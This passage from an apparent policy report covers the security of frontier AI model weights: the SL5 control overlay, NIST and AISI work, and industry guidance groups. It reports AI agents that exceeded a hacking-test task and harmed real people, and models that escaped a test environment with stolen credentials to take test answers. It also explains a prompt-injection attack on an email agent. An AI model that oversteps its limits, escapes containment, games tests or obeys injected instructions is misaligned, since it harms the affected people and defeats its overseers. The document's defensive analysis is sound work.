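They give three reasons for choosing an overlay. High-security organisations already use the catalogue and have tested it in practice. Those organisations can adopt the additions without starting again. Readers see only what SL5 changes, without having to read hundreds of familiar requirements.

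This first version has 43 controls in 10 families. It covers only measures that a company has to start preparing years before it needs them, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Ten of the controls mostly refer the reader to existing NIST guidance on supply chains, so the count slightly overstates how much is new. Three of the requirements show what a data centre would have to do.

The first concerns buying chips. Under the catalogue, an organisation should put its security requirements into purchase contracts. The overlay lists what an AI chip must have: a key store that the rest of the computer can't reach, memory that only the chip controls, encrypted connections to other chips, protection against tampering, and a way to prove its identity and what software it is running. The chip must also run only code with an approved signature.

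A chip maker has to design these features in before tape-out, when it sends the finished design to the factory. A developer that wants SL5 in 2028 therefore has to negotiate with the maker while the chip is still being designed. When chips arrive, the data centre tests a sample, for instance by trying to read protected memory from the host computer and by loading unsigned software to see whether the chip rejects it.

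Under the same entry, any system that handles the weights has to sit in a shielded rack, because working chips give off faint radio signals that a well-equipped spy can read. The shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether racks inside an already shielded building need the full amount, a question that a mock data centre could help answer.

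The second requirement limits outgoing data. RAND had already proposed hardware limits on output, and the Task Force designed a whole workplace around them. The company keeps its weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a larger network that has no connection to the outside. Each enclave has a physical cap on outgoing data, fits inside a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Anything too big for the cap leaves on a hand-carried encrypted disk.

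The data centre stays within the cap by putting the systems that need heavy access to the weights inside the enclave. It can also delete a model's lengthy reasoning and send out only the answer. Researchers can't write code interactively inside the enclave, because every program must be tested and signed before it goes in. They can still experiment quickly on the wider SL5 network, in confined environments that don't hold the weights.

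These rules may be a heavy burden for a developer that spreads one training run over several sites, because the sites need to exchange updates constantly and the updates would have to travel by disk. The authors suggest a daily exchange, which they call speculative, and concede that such training may be infeasible. They also leave the size of the cap to each company. An engineer who reads this control learns what kind of device to install but not what cap to set, which is a milder form of the vagueness in the companies' own policies.

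The third requirement controls who may enter. The catalogue suggests that an organisation limit unescorted access to people with security clearances. A private company can't grant government clearances, so the Task Force created its own scheme of five Sensitivity Levels. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff one level down and cooling technicians, must be escorted throughout and have their actions logged.

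Keeping two such people in one room around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff, not counting anyone needed to escort technicians. Each person has to complete a private version of the long questionnaire the US government uses for clearances, attend an interview and supply references, whom the company also interviews. The company repeats the screening every 13 months.

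A company can't search intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues say that adequate vetting may need the government's help or new legal powers. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring of staff, and nobody has settled how to screen people from abroad to an equivalent standard. These obstacles are legal, so a prototype won't help much. The company's own security chief would also certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance.

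### A government version

Nevo proposes that the US government lead much of the same work. In a "sprint" lasting two to three years, the White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the defence, commerce, energy and intelligence agencies. The aim, like the Task Force's, is to make SL5 available, whether or not it is used.

The plan covers software, hardware, personnel, facilities and security operations. For example, the National Security Agency would share its techniques for finding flaws in code, and DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does. The Commerce Department would map where AI hardware comes from, including the shipping routes, and the government might stockpile critical components as it does oil.

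Nevo proposes a feasibility study for the buildings, then small pilots, then full-scale construction. The pilots would run finished models but not do the main training. Agencies could use them to test equipment, train staff and, in an emergency, secure a model found to be dangerous only after training. The full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

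Nevo and the Task Force both think a small trial should come before a large commitment. Nevo's version has much more money and can use state hackers as testers, and Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely to be built without government support. But Nevo's programme is spread over many agencies, so it faces the problem Pressman and Wildavsky described of needing too many agreements. Nevo partly guards against this by choosing actions that would each be useful alone, so that one agency's refusal wouldn't stop the rest.

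A single government body that writes policy and helps carry it out could avoid some of that coordination. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, already partly combines these roles.

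### Carrying findings between companies and agencies

The Frontier Security Institute combines fewer jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, announced the institute on 2 June 2026 as a "translation layer" between frontier AI and the national security agencies. The announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), lists the institute's head as Isaac "Ike" Harris, a 23-year Navy veteran and former Pentagon adviser on China and technology security.

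The Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security* gives three reasons why companies and agencies need a go-between. Companies that exchange findings directly risk breaking antitrust law. They can't speak openly about a rival's capabilities or about threats they have discovered through their own systems. The government lacks the technical depth and the speed to keep up. So the institute collects findings from several companies, removes the names and rewrites the result for officials.

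It also works with the company Scale AI on a way to test models for military uses, studies how AI affects nuclear deterrence, and runs a week-long course for federal policymakers with George Mason University. By July it had appointed its first fellows.

Anonymity is a better argument for a clearinghouse than antitrust. A company that has just discovered a weakness in its defences may be willing to tell a discreet intermediary but not its competitors. The claim that antitrust concerns make a clearinghouse necessary looks overstated, since developers already share some security methods through the Frontier Model Forum.

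The institute, though, provides only one of the things needed to close the implementation gap. It can help an agency understand what developers need, and its staff evaluate models, but none of its four programmes involves writing or installing security controls. A company that already knows it needs better chips and vetted staff would get more from the Task Force.

### Signs of adoption

No organisation has reached SL5, as the Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges, and there is no public sign that a frontier developer has committed to the new standard, though developers have helped write it. The acknowledgements list Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, Jason Clinton, the deputy head at Anthropic, and a former head from Google DeepMind. Being listed doesn't necessarily mean endorsement, according to the same page.

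The institute says its work on AI risk once inspired Anthropic to launch a tracker on the company's Transparency Hub. In that case a developer did act on the institute's work, but publishing a web page costs far less than building a shielded data centre.

Current security is still far below the target. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. However, Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws.

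In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If both estimates are about right, the companies have risen by at most one level in a year and a half. This is a poor test of the Task Force, because its measures take years and aim at a higher level. A chip contract that specifies SL5 features, or a building under construction with shielded rooms, would be better evidence, but no developer appears to have announced either.

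### Authority, money and the unused option

The most obvious objection to a combined body is that it can't compel anyone to act. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

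Supporters can reply that a government must know what to require before it can require it. An official who wanted to mandate SL5 in 2024 would have had only RAND's list, which RAND said was not a standard. The Task Force has now written part of a standard, in a format that federal agencies already use. Nevo leaves open whether adoption should be compulsory, rewarded or voluntary, and Thiergart suggests rewards, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a given level. This reply is a good answer to the charge that the work is pointless without authority, but it doesn't show that companies would adopt SL5 voluntarily, and their record so far suggests they would be slow.

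Critics can also point to the reliance on donors and AI developers. Coefficient Giving funded the Task Force's launch, and the think tank that housed it lists Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's cloud business among its 2025 donors. The Center for AI Safety funds the Frontier Security Institute, which has separate leadership. A donor can lose interest well before 2028. The developers' goodwill is harder still to replace, because the Task Force needs their engineers to explain how the work is done and their cooperation to make a prototype realistic. A developer that disliked a requirement could stop cooperating.

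In the standard, the group asks the companies to disconnect their networks, ban windows and station two vetted staff in every protected room. These demands give some reassurance that the group isn't anxious to please the companies. Reiner reports that the security chief of one AI company encouraged the group to keep pushing. But the companies have given up very little so far, and their goodwill will be tested more when a requirement threatens to delay a training run.

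The strongest objection is that the Task Force may prepare measures that nobody ever activates. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, which is true of research and prototypes. But a company can activate the measures within the promised six months only if it already has the right chips, a suitable building and vetted people to run it. Thiergart and colleagues are clear that a company can't retrofit these things at short notice. Somebody therefore has to pay for most of SL5 before anyone decides to use it, and competition gives each developer a reason to let the others go first. If nobody pays, there will be a standard in 2028 that no company can put into effect within six months.

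The Task Force's best reply is that much of the work is useful below SL5. Output limits and approved-software rules are already on RAND's list for SL4, and a chip that guards its own memory would also protect weights from ordinary criminals. A developer could adopt these measures for present needs and be closer to SL5 afterwards. The mock data centre could also replace guesses with measurements. These could help settle the dispute among RAND's experts over output limits, and a developer asked to accept an air gap will want to know how many hours a week each researcher would lose.

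## The case for public standards institutes

The SL5 Task Force wrote its standard as an overlay on a catalogue of controls that NIST has maintained since 2005. Supporters of public standards institutes want an agency like NIST to write the AI requirements too, even though such an agency usually can't punish anyone who ignores them.

Security rules can favour particular companies, which is one reason to have a public institute write them. The Task Force's rule that each Weight Enclave must fit inside one building would cost a developer with a single enormous site much less than a rival that trains across several. If the first developer's engineers had drafted the rule, the rival would have good reason to suspect their motives. NIST doesn't sell models, but it does have to ask developers how their systems work, so it may pick up some of their biases along with their knowledge.

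Governments also know things that companies don't. Testers can better judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon if they know which steps past weapons programmes failed at, and much of that information is secret. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, argued in October 2024 that state-backed evaluators have unique expertise in judging national security risks. Government knowledge is also useful for protecting models, since intelligence agencies know better than anyone how foreign intelligence services get into companies.

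Finally, a standards institute gives laws and contracts something to refer to. A statute that listed approved encryption methods would soon be out of date, but one that refers to a recognised standard can stay the same while the institute revises the standard. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to explain how their published frameworks incorporate national and international standards. The requirement does little to protect model weights as long as the standards leave out controls such as output limits.

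### NIST and its centre for AI

NIST is part of the US Commerce Department. Anyone may use its security guidance, and federal agencies have to follow some of it, including its catalogue of security controls. Cloud companies that want federal customers must also meet controls from the catalogue, which makes it compulsory for a large part of the technology industry even though it is voluntary for most of the economy.

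Most of NIST's work on frontier AI takes place in a centre that began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably follows from an executive order of September 2026, in which President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). "SI" in recent NIST documents therefore generally means AI.

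NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for abilities that threaten national security, such as hacking or help with chemical and biological weapons. It also looks for hidden flaws in foreign models. The tests it leads are unclassified, and it works on methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. It also helps the rest of NIST write security guidelines and helps companies develop voluntary standards.

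NIST also runs an AI consortium of outside organisations, which it renamed in May 2026. According to NIST, the consortium has six task groups working on how to measure and evaluate AI. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, operates a separate centre on NIST's behalf for using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks (MITRE, 2025).

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, is a good example of what these agencies can produce together. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents (AI systems that can take actions by themselves). They address cases where an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks through its operator's restrictions. The practices include giving an agent only the access its task requires, sending its network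 traffic through a monitored gateway, and paying particular attention to any route by which it could copy model weights. Attention to those routes would also help protect the weights from human thieves.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a consultation meeting in May that drew more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The findings, which NIST published in November, list an update to its general guidelines on responding to cyberattacks as future work. In the meantime, frontier developers have the ten practices, which are shorter and easier to revise than the guidelines.

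### From draft to daily use

Ordinary organisations are more likely to encounter NIST's AI work through the Cyber AI Profile. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's widely used list of security outcomes, grouped under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile adapts the list to a particular purpose. NIST published a draft of the Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, covering the protection of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. The draft gives each outcome on the list a suggested priority in each area.

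NIST then took public comments until the end of January 2026. Two industry groups run by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy responded. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked NIST to explain how the Profile fits with its other frameworks, so that companies could adopt it more easily. It also said the draft didn't cover how to identify and authorise AI agents that act without human supervision, or how to tell an agent from a person. The Hacking Policy Council asked NIST to separate security flaws from problems such as bias and false answers, because organisations find, fix and disclose the two kinds of problem in different ways. It also asked for protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

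Most of these requests would make the Profile clearer or more complete, and none looks like an attempt to seriously weaken it. But the process favours organisations that can pay someone to read and respond to long drafts. A small water company is unlikely to have commented, though it may need the guidance more than the Coalition's members do.

An electricity company, for example, might apply the Profile to an AI assistant that answers engineers' questions. One outcome in the framework, PR.AA-05, calls for "least privilege", meaning that each person or program gets only the access it needs. The company would record that the assistant can currently read every file on the shared drive, then set a target of letting it read only the maintenance manuals. The IT department would be responsible for closing the gap, with a named owner and a deadline. The company could also put the requirement into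 its contract with the next AI supplier.

In Choi's model, this containment makes it worthwhile for a firm to use more capable AI. The October practices cite the same outcome, PR.AA-05, for limiting agents' access at frontier developers. With a shared code, a supplier, an auditor and a customer can be sure they are discussing the same requirement.

The Profile lets the company choose its method, and NIST doesn't check the result. More specific guidance should come from the overlays for AI that NIST proposed in August 2025. Like the Task Force's standard, these add to the big catalogue of controls. They cover uses of AI from chatbots to teams of agents, with a separate set for AI developers. NIST didn't design the Profile or the overlays around the billion-dollar state operations that SL5 is meant to stop, so a frontier developer would still need something like the Task Force's work to defend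 against them.

Another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), could matter more to frontier developers. In it, CAISSI invites comments on how to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task when they have AI to help them. Comments are open for 90 days, until 22 February 2027. Anthropic's trigger for ASL-3 security depends partly on a judgement of this kind, which the company has found hard to make. An agreed way to measure uplift could make it harder for any developer to argue that it doesn't need to buy security equipment yet, though it wouldn't cover what equipment to buy.

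### Britain's plan for best practice

In September 2026 the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with suitable transparency. AISI published its contribution, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), on 12 October. The central problem it identifies is that AI capabilities have outgrown several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. Risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building and testing a model. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the plan as technical guidance on gaps in training and evaluation.

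AISI is right to worry about the earlier stages, because a check just before release comes too late if the model was stolen during training. It also misses models that developers never release.

AISI has faced such risks itself. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to mimic the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

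The incident is embarrassing for a body that hopes to define best practice. Still, AISI published what went wrong and what it changed, and several other organisations had similar incidents. AISI's changes resemble what the American agencies recommended a few weeks later, including restricted network access and close monitoring. Public bodies are therefore starting to agree on how to contain AI agents, partly because at least one of them learned from its own incident.

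AISI wants to develop its practices with the companies and other partners, and hopes the results can later inform formal technical standards. It says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Developing practices before standards makes sense while the methods are new. A developer can try out a way of monitoring its agents, AISI can attack it, and both can change it within weeks. Once a formal standard includes the method, changing it requires another round of drafting and consent.

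Staying voluntary may also help AISI gain access to companies' systems. Its publications list includes joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on model security, agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and attacks on the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. Companies would have less reason to offer their monitors for attack if they expected a fine for every weakness.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

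Formal standards come from bodies with agreed procedures for drafting and approval. The best-known international ones are ISO and the IEC, whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint standard ISO/IEC 27001 covers the management of information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. No general law makes companies adopt either, but customers can refuse to buy from a supplier without a certificate, which requires an outside audit. International standards also have some influence on regulation, because world trade rules generally call for governments to base technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist.

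These two standards mainly cover company management. An auditor checks whether the company has assessed its risks, assigned responsibility for them and followed up on problems. Such an audit would help with the governance vacuum that Salahuddin and colleagues describe, in which no department takes responsibility for the problem. It would reveal little about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model, and a frontier developer could hold both certificates while falling far short of SL4.

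The European Union has a more powerful method. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Lawyers could dispute what "adequate" means for years, so the European Commission can ask European standards bodies to settle it by writing a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that any company following it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company may use other methods, but it then has to show that they are good enough, so most companies will find it cheaper to follow the standard.

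Until these models have a harmonised standard, their developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. But the method depends on someone finishing the standards, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards for those systems weren't ready.

A standard can also gradually become law. In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for the security of internet-connected household products, such as cameras and baby monitors. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, had turned it into a European standard by 2020. Since April 2024 British law has required manufacturers to meet three basic requirements drawn from it, including a ban on using the same default password on every device.

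AI security has begun to follow the same path. The British government published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April. AISI's new practices could follow. If household products are any guide, though, only the simplest measures will become law, and output limits or tamper-proof chips are much more complex than a ban on default passwords.

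Public institutes are also trying to agree among themselves. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network's first best-practice document, completed in July 2026, covers how to evaluate models, so it bears on security mainly by helping to decide which models need the strongest protection.

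### Help from government, without a rulebook

RAND has considered a version in which government gives developers practical help as well as guidance. Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches to securing frontier AI. Three would require developers to meet common security standards, at least if they join the scheme or want federal customers. In the fourth, companies would regulate themselves and work with the government voluntarily. Companies and the government would develop standards together and share intelligence about threats. Developers would also get more access to government penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and personnel vetting.

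Much of this is help a developer can't buy. Thiergart and colleagues found that a private company can't search intelligence files when it vets an employee. Even the best commercial testers don't have access to the secret software flaws that a state's own hackers can use.

Shared intelligence could change a developer's controls quickly. Suppose an American agency learns that a foreign intelligence service has an unpublished way into a certain make of encryption device, and that a frontier developer uses this device to link two of its sites. The agency might be unable to explain how it knows, but it could still tell a few people at the company with security clearances which device is unsafe and what signs of a break-in to look for.

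The security team would search its records for those signs and put a device from a second manufacturer behind the first, as the SL5 standard requires. It might also stop sending weights over that link until it had finished. Without the warning, the team might have spent the month on phishing emails, a sensible priority for a company with only public information. If the service already had a foothold deeper in the network, the new device alone wouldn't remove it.

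Mitch and colleagues rate this approach as low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood of compliance, the lowest ratings among the four, because it would improve only certain areas and only at companies that take part. They count the lack of any burden on developers in its favour. That seems slightly generous, since acting on a warning like the one above takes money and staff time, although developers can decline to do so.

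They would choose between the four approaches according to how dangerous frontier AI is. Voluntary partnership may be enough for someone with a moderate view of the risks, while someone who expects catastrophic harm has reason to want enforced standards. Giving developers intelligence and realistic tests would still be useful under a stricter scheme, because few of them could comply on their own with a law that ordered them to stop state hackers.

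### No powers and a changeable mandate

If guidance is optional, a developer under pressure can skip the expensive parts. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised this problem in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised AISI's work but noted that AISI isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee found ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to halt their deployment.

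AISI's supporters share some of this worry. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. It also warns that AISI's access to new models has come under threat, because that access depends on the companies' goodwill. Ministers seem to accept that goodwill has limits. The day after AISI published its plan, the government announced changes to legislation and incident response (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). In the United States, a June executive order led to talks with AI companies about standards for releasing new models, but *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes these standards as voluntary too.

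An institute doesn't need its own powers if others use its work. The US centre has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI testing at the point of purchase. Companies that want government business then have a commercial reason to do well in the tests. European regulators can get a similar effect from a harmonised standard.

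Purchasing power is limited in this field, though, because it works on products that a company wants to sell, and some of the models most useful to a thief are internal ones that customers never see. A buyer could make a contract depend on the security of the whole company, including its internal models. That would demand much more than a product test, and a developer with plenty of other customers might turn the contract down.

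Public institutes also serve whoever is in government. CAISI's current mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which could put its staff in a difficult position if a foreign regulator proposed a good security rule that American companies disliked. In July 2026 its director resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A developer may reasonably hesitate to share its weaknesses without knowing who will run the centre next year.

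The institutes' technical work has changed less than their names. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in December 2024, when both had "safety" in their names. In July 2026, after both had dropped the word, they jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Both parties have kept NIST's catalogue of controls under four presidents since 2005 because agencies and their suppliers rely on it every day.

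That record gives more reason to expect documents to last than teams. A new administration would have to persuade thousands of organisations to stop using the catalogue, but it could close a testing programme by cutting its budget. Supporters of CAISI and AISI therefore have good reason to put the best current practices into published standards and government contracts soon, even if the first versions are rough.

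## The case for industry practice groups

Engineers at AI companies and software suppliers were solving their own problems when they developed much of the best practice that NIST and AISI hope to write down. Industry practice groups ask those engineers to write the guidance themselves.

Supporters argue that practitioners know from daily work what a company can install. Security staff are also more likely to take advice from people who face the same attackers than from an official who has never run a data centre. A practice group can change its guidance without formal consent, so it can respond to a new kind of attack within weeks, while a standards institute might still be collecting comments.

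### Three ways to write guidance

The Frontier Model Forum is a small group of the companies with the most to protect: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When it launched in 2023, it was open to companies that build and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to join shared projects, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Representatives of the members sit on its board.

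The Frontier Model Forum holds workshops for security specialists and AI researchers. Its staff then look for approaches its members agree on, drawing on the members' publications and advice from their security experts. Outsiders also comment where possible. The first result, *Foundational Security Practices* (July 2024), recommends, for example, that companies encrypt model weights in storage and in transit and require at least two administrators to act together on any security-critical task.

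The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is broader and includes companies that sell or use AI as well as those that build it. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, by two Google security executives (Adkins and Venables, 2024), lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the founders, alongside suppliers such as Cisco and Nvidia and the payments company PayPal. OASIS Open, an international standards consortium, hosts the coalition. Companies can sponsor CoSAI, which develops its drafts in public and lets outside engineers contribute to them.

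One of the two frameworks in OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) covers how to sign a model. The developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. A customer who downloads the model computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signed one. If anyone has changed even a single weight, the two won't match. Signing therefore protects against tampering after release, but not against theft, and it can't reveal a flaw planted before signing.

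The AI Exchange is the most open of the three. It is a project of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for free guides to software security. The Exchange publishes an online catalogue of threats to AI systems and controls against them, and anyone can propose a change. Its founder, Rob van der Veer, also co-edits the security standard for the EU's AI Act, so what volunteers write could influence the rules that developers have to meet.

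None of the three groups publicly requires its members to install anything it recommends. The Forum notes that its 2024 recommendations may not suit every company in every situation.

### What one guideline asks of an engineer

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is specific enough to change what engineers build. Suppose an engineer is making an agent that sorts a manager's email and writes replies. A stranger sends the manager a message with hidden instructions to collect and forward confidential emails. The agent can't reliably tell the stranger's instructions from the manager's, so it may send them. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection.

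The attack works only if the agent can read material from strangers, reach private data and send messages out. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the Forum describes a rule that no agent in riskier uses may have all three abilities at once. To follow it, the engineer could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, block its access to sensitive parts of the inbox, or let it send messages only to approved addresses.

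The engineer should also enforce the limit outside the model, because a cleverly written email might override an instruction not to write to strangers. A mail server that rejects every address not on the list will block such messages even if the agent tries to send them. The Forum also recommends running agents in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), giving them as little access as possible, and asking a person to confirm anything irreversible, though it warns that people may approve these requests without reading them.

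Each of these limits makes the agent less useful. A sales team, for example, needs to hear from strangers. Even messages from trusted senders may be unsafe, because an attacker may have taken over a sender's account. The Forum leaves the choice to the company and doesn't define which uses are risky enough for the rule, so a busy manager could decide that none are.

The same reasoning applies inside a frontier developer. A coding agent that can reach the model weights and also reads public code from the internet already has two of the three abilities. Cutting its outside connections would leave it no direct way to send the weights out, even if it followed an instruction hidden in that code.

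### What rivals tell each other

Some of what practitioners know is too sensitive to publish, because explaining how an intruder got in helps other intruders as well as defenders. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share such information in confidence. The agreement covers flaws in models (such as ways of getting round their safeguards), threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had already helped to warn researchers at rival companies about weaknesses that Anthropic was publishing and misuse that OpenAI had found, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

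The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety or security. If attackers posed as a recruitment firm to approach engineers with access to model weights at one member company, that company could share the false firm's web address, and the other five could search their email records for it the same day. They could use the address to find intruders or train staff, but not to embarrass a competitor.

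According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of prompts that defeat safeguards and information about security vulnerabilities, and the Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the group. The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or triggers a legal duty to report. This is probably true of near misses, which a company could easily keep to itself. But the argument also suits companies that would rather not report serious incidents to anyone.

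The Open Secure AI Alliance, a newer group, wants to collect incident reports from many more companies. It formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken test answers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had used stolen credentials and unknown software flaws. On 4 August the alliance proposed guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Hugging Face helped lead the drafting, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat.

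Under the proposal, organisations could report AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses to the alliance through a confidential channel. The alliance would analyse each report, notify anyone affected and look for controls that keep failing across its membership, then base its recommendations on those failures. This could correct a weakness in the usual way of writing guidance, in which experts list the measures they think should work.

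The alliance produced its draft within about a week, which supports the claim that practice groups are fast, though a draft released for comment is only the start. The Forum has moved more slowly. Its *AI Security Workstream* page lists three publications between July 2024 and February 2026.

Alliance members are also giving away software, which engineers can use sooner than advice. For example, one of Red Hat's contributions links an organisation's written policy to the rules that govern AI software while it runs. But as of early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hadn't joined, so SAFE might miss reports from the companies whose agents are most capable of breaking out of a test.

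### MOSAIC and the conflicting guidance

So many groups write guidance that engineers have trouble choosing which to follow. Rob Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says that students who ask which AI security framework to use get different answers from sources they respect. The institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) attributes real incidents to this confusion. However, its evidence is a survey in which 27 per cent of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills, rather than to confusion over frameworks.

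The complaint is credible because people who write the guidance share it. On 21 April 2026 the AI Exchange and SANS held an invitation-only meeting in Arlington, near Washington, where the organisations present agreed to coordinate as MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). MOSAIC lists eight founding participants: the AI Exchange, OWASP's separate project on generative AI, SANS, NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Each remains independent and keeps its own documents.

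The AI Exchange contributed a shared taxonomy, which links related terms and controls in different documents. The taxonomy runs on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that maps passages from many standards to a common list of requirements, so a reader of one standard can find the matching passages in the others. There seems to be room for such work, since West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, found a meaningful gap in research comparing AI frameworks, particularly their technical controls.

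Least privilege is an example of how a link can help. NIST's outcome PR.AA-05 calls for it but does not specify a method. Safeguard 6.8 in the Center for Internet Security's Controls gives a procedure that covers much of the same outcome. The organisation writes down the access each role needs, then checks at least once a year that nobody has more.

An electricity company that has adopted PR.AA-05 for its AI assistant could follow the link to Safeguard 6.8, which would lead it to define a role for the assistant with access only to the maintenance manuals, and to schedule a yearly review. The two entries aren't interchangeable, though. A yearly review may suit an employee whose job rarely changes, but any software update can give an AI assistant a new tool. The company would be wise to review the assistant's access after each update, but it would have to work that out for itself.

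MOSAIC's founders had different ambitions for it. In May, the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) promised working groups that would begin immediately, with clear best practices to follow. Van der Veer's email to OWASP's board, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026), was more cautious. It described the worst case as a map of existing initiatives and a list of issues to settle, with few participants. Although MOSAIC was meant to reduce duplication, Van der Veer also asked the board to approve the project quickly so that no other participant would set up a competing online workspace.

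By June 2026 MOSAIC had a website, a public workspace and a test version of the taxonomy. OWASP's *MOSAIC* workspace had no published releases, and MOSAIC's *News & announcements* page reported only the group's founding. Two months is a short time for eight organisations to agree on a definition of "risk", but the most useful product so far is the taxonomy, which one participant brought to the first meeting.

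### No measure of changed practice

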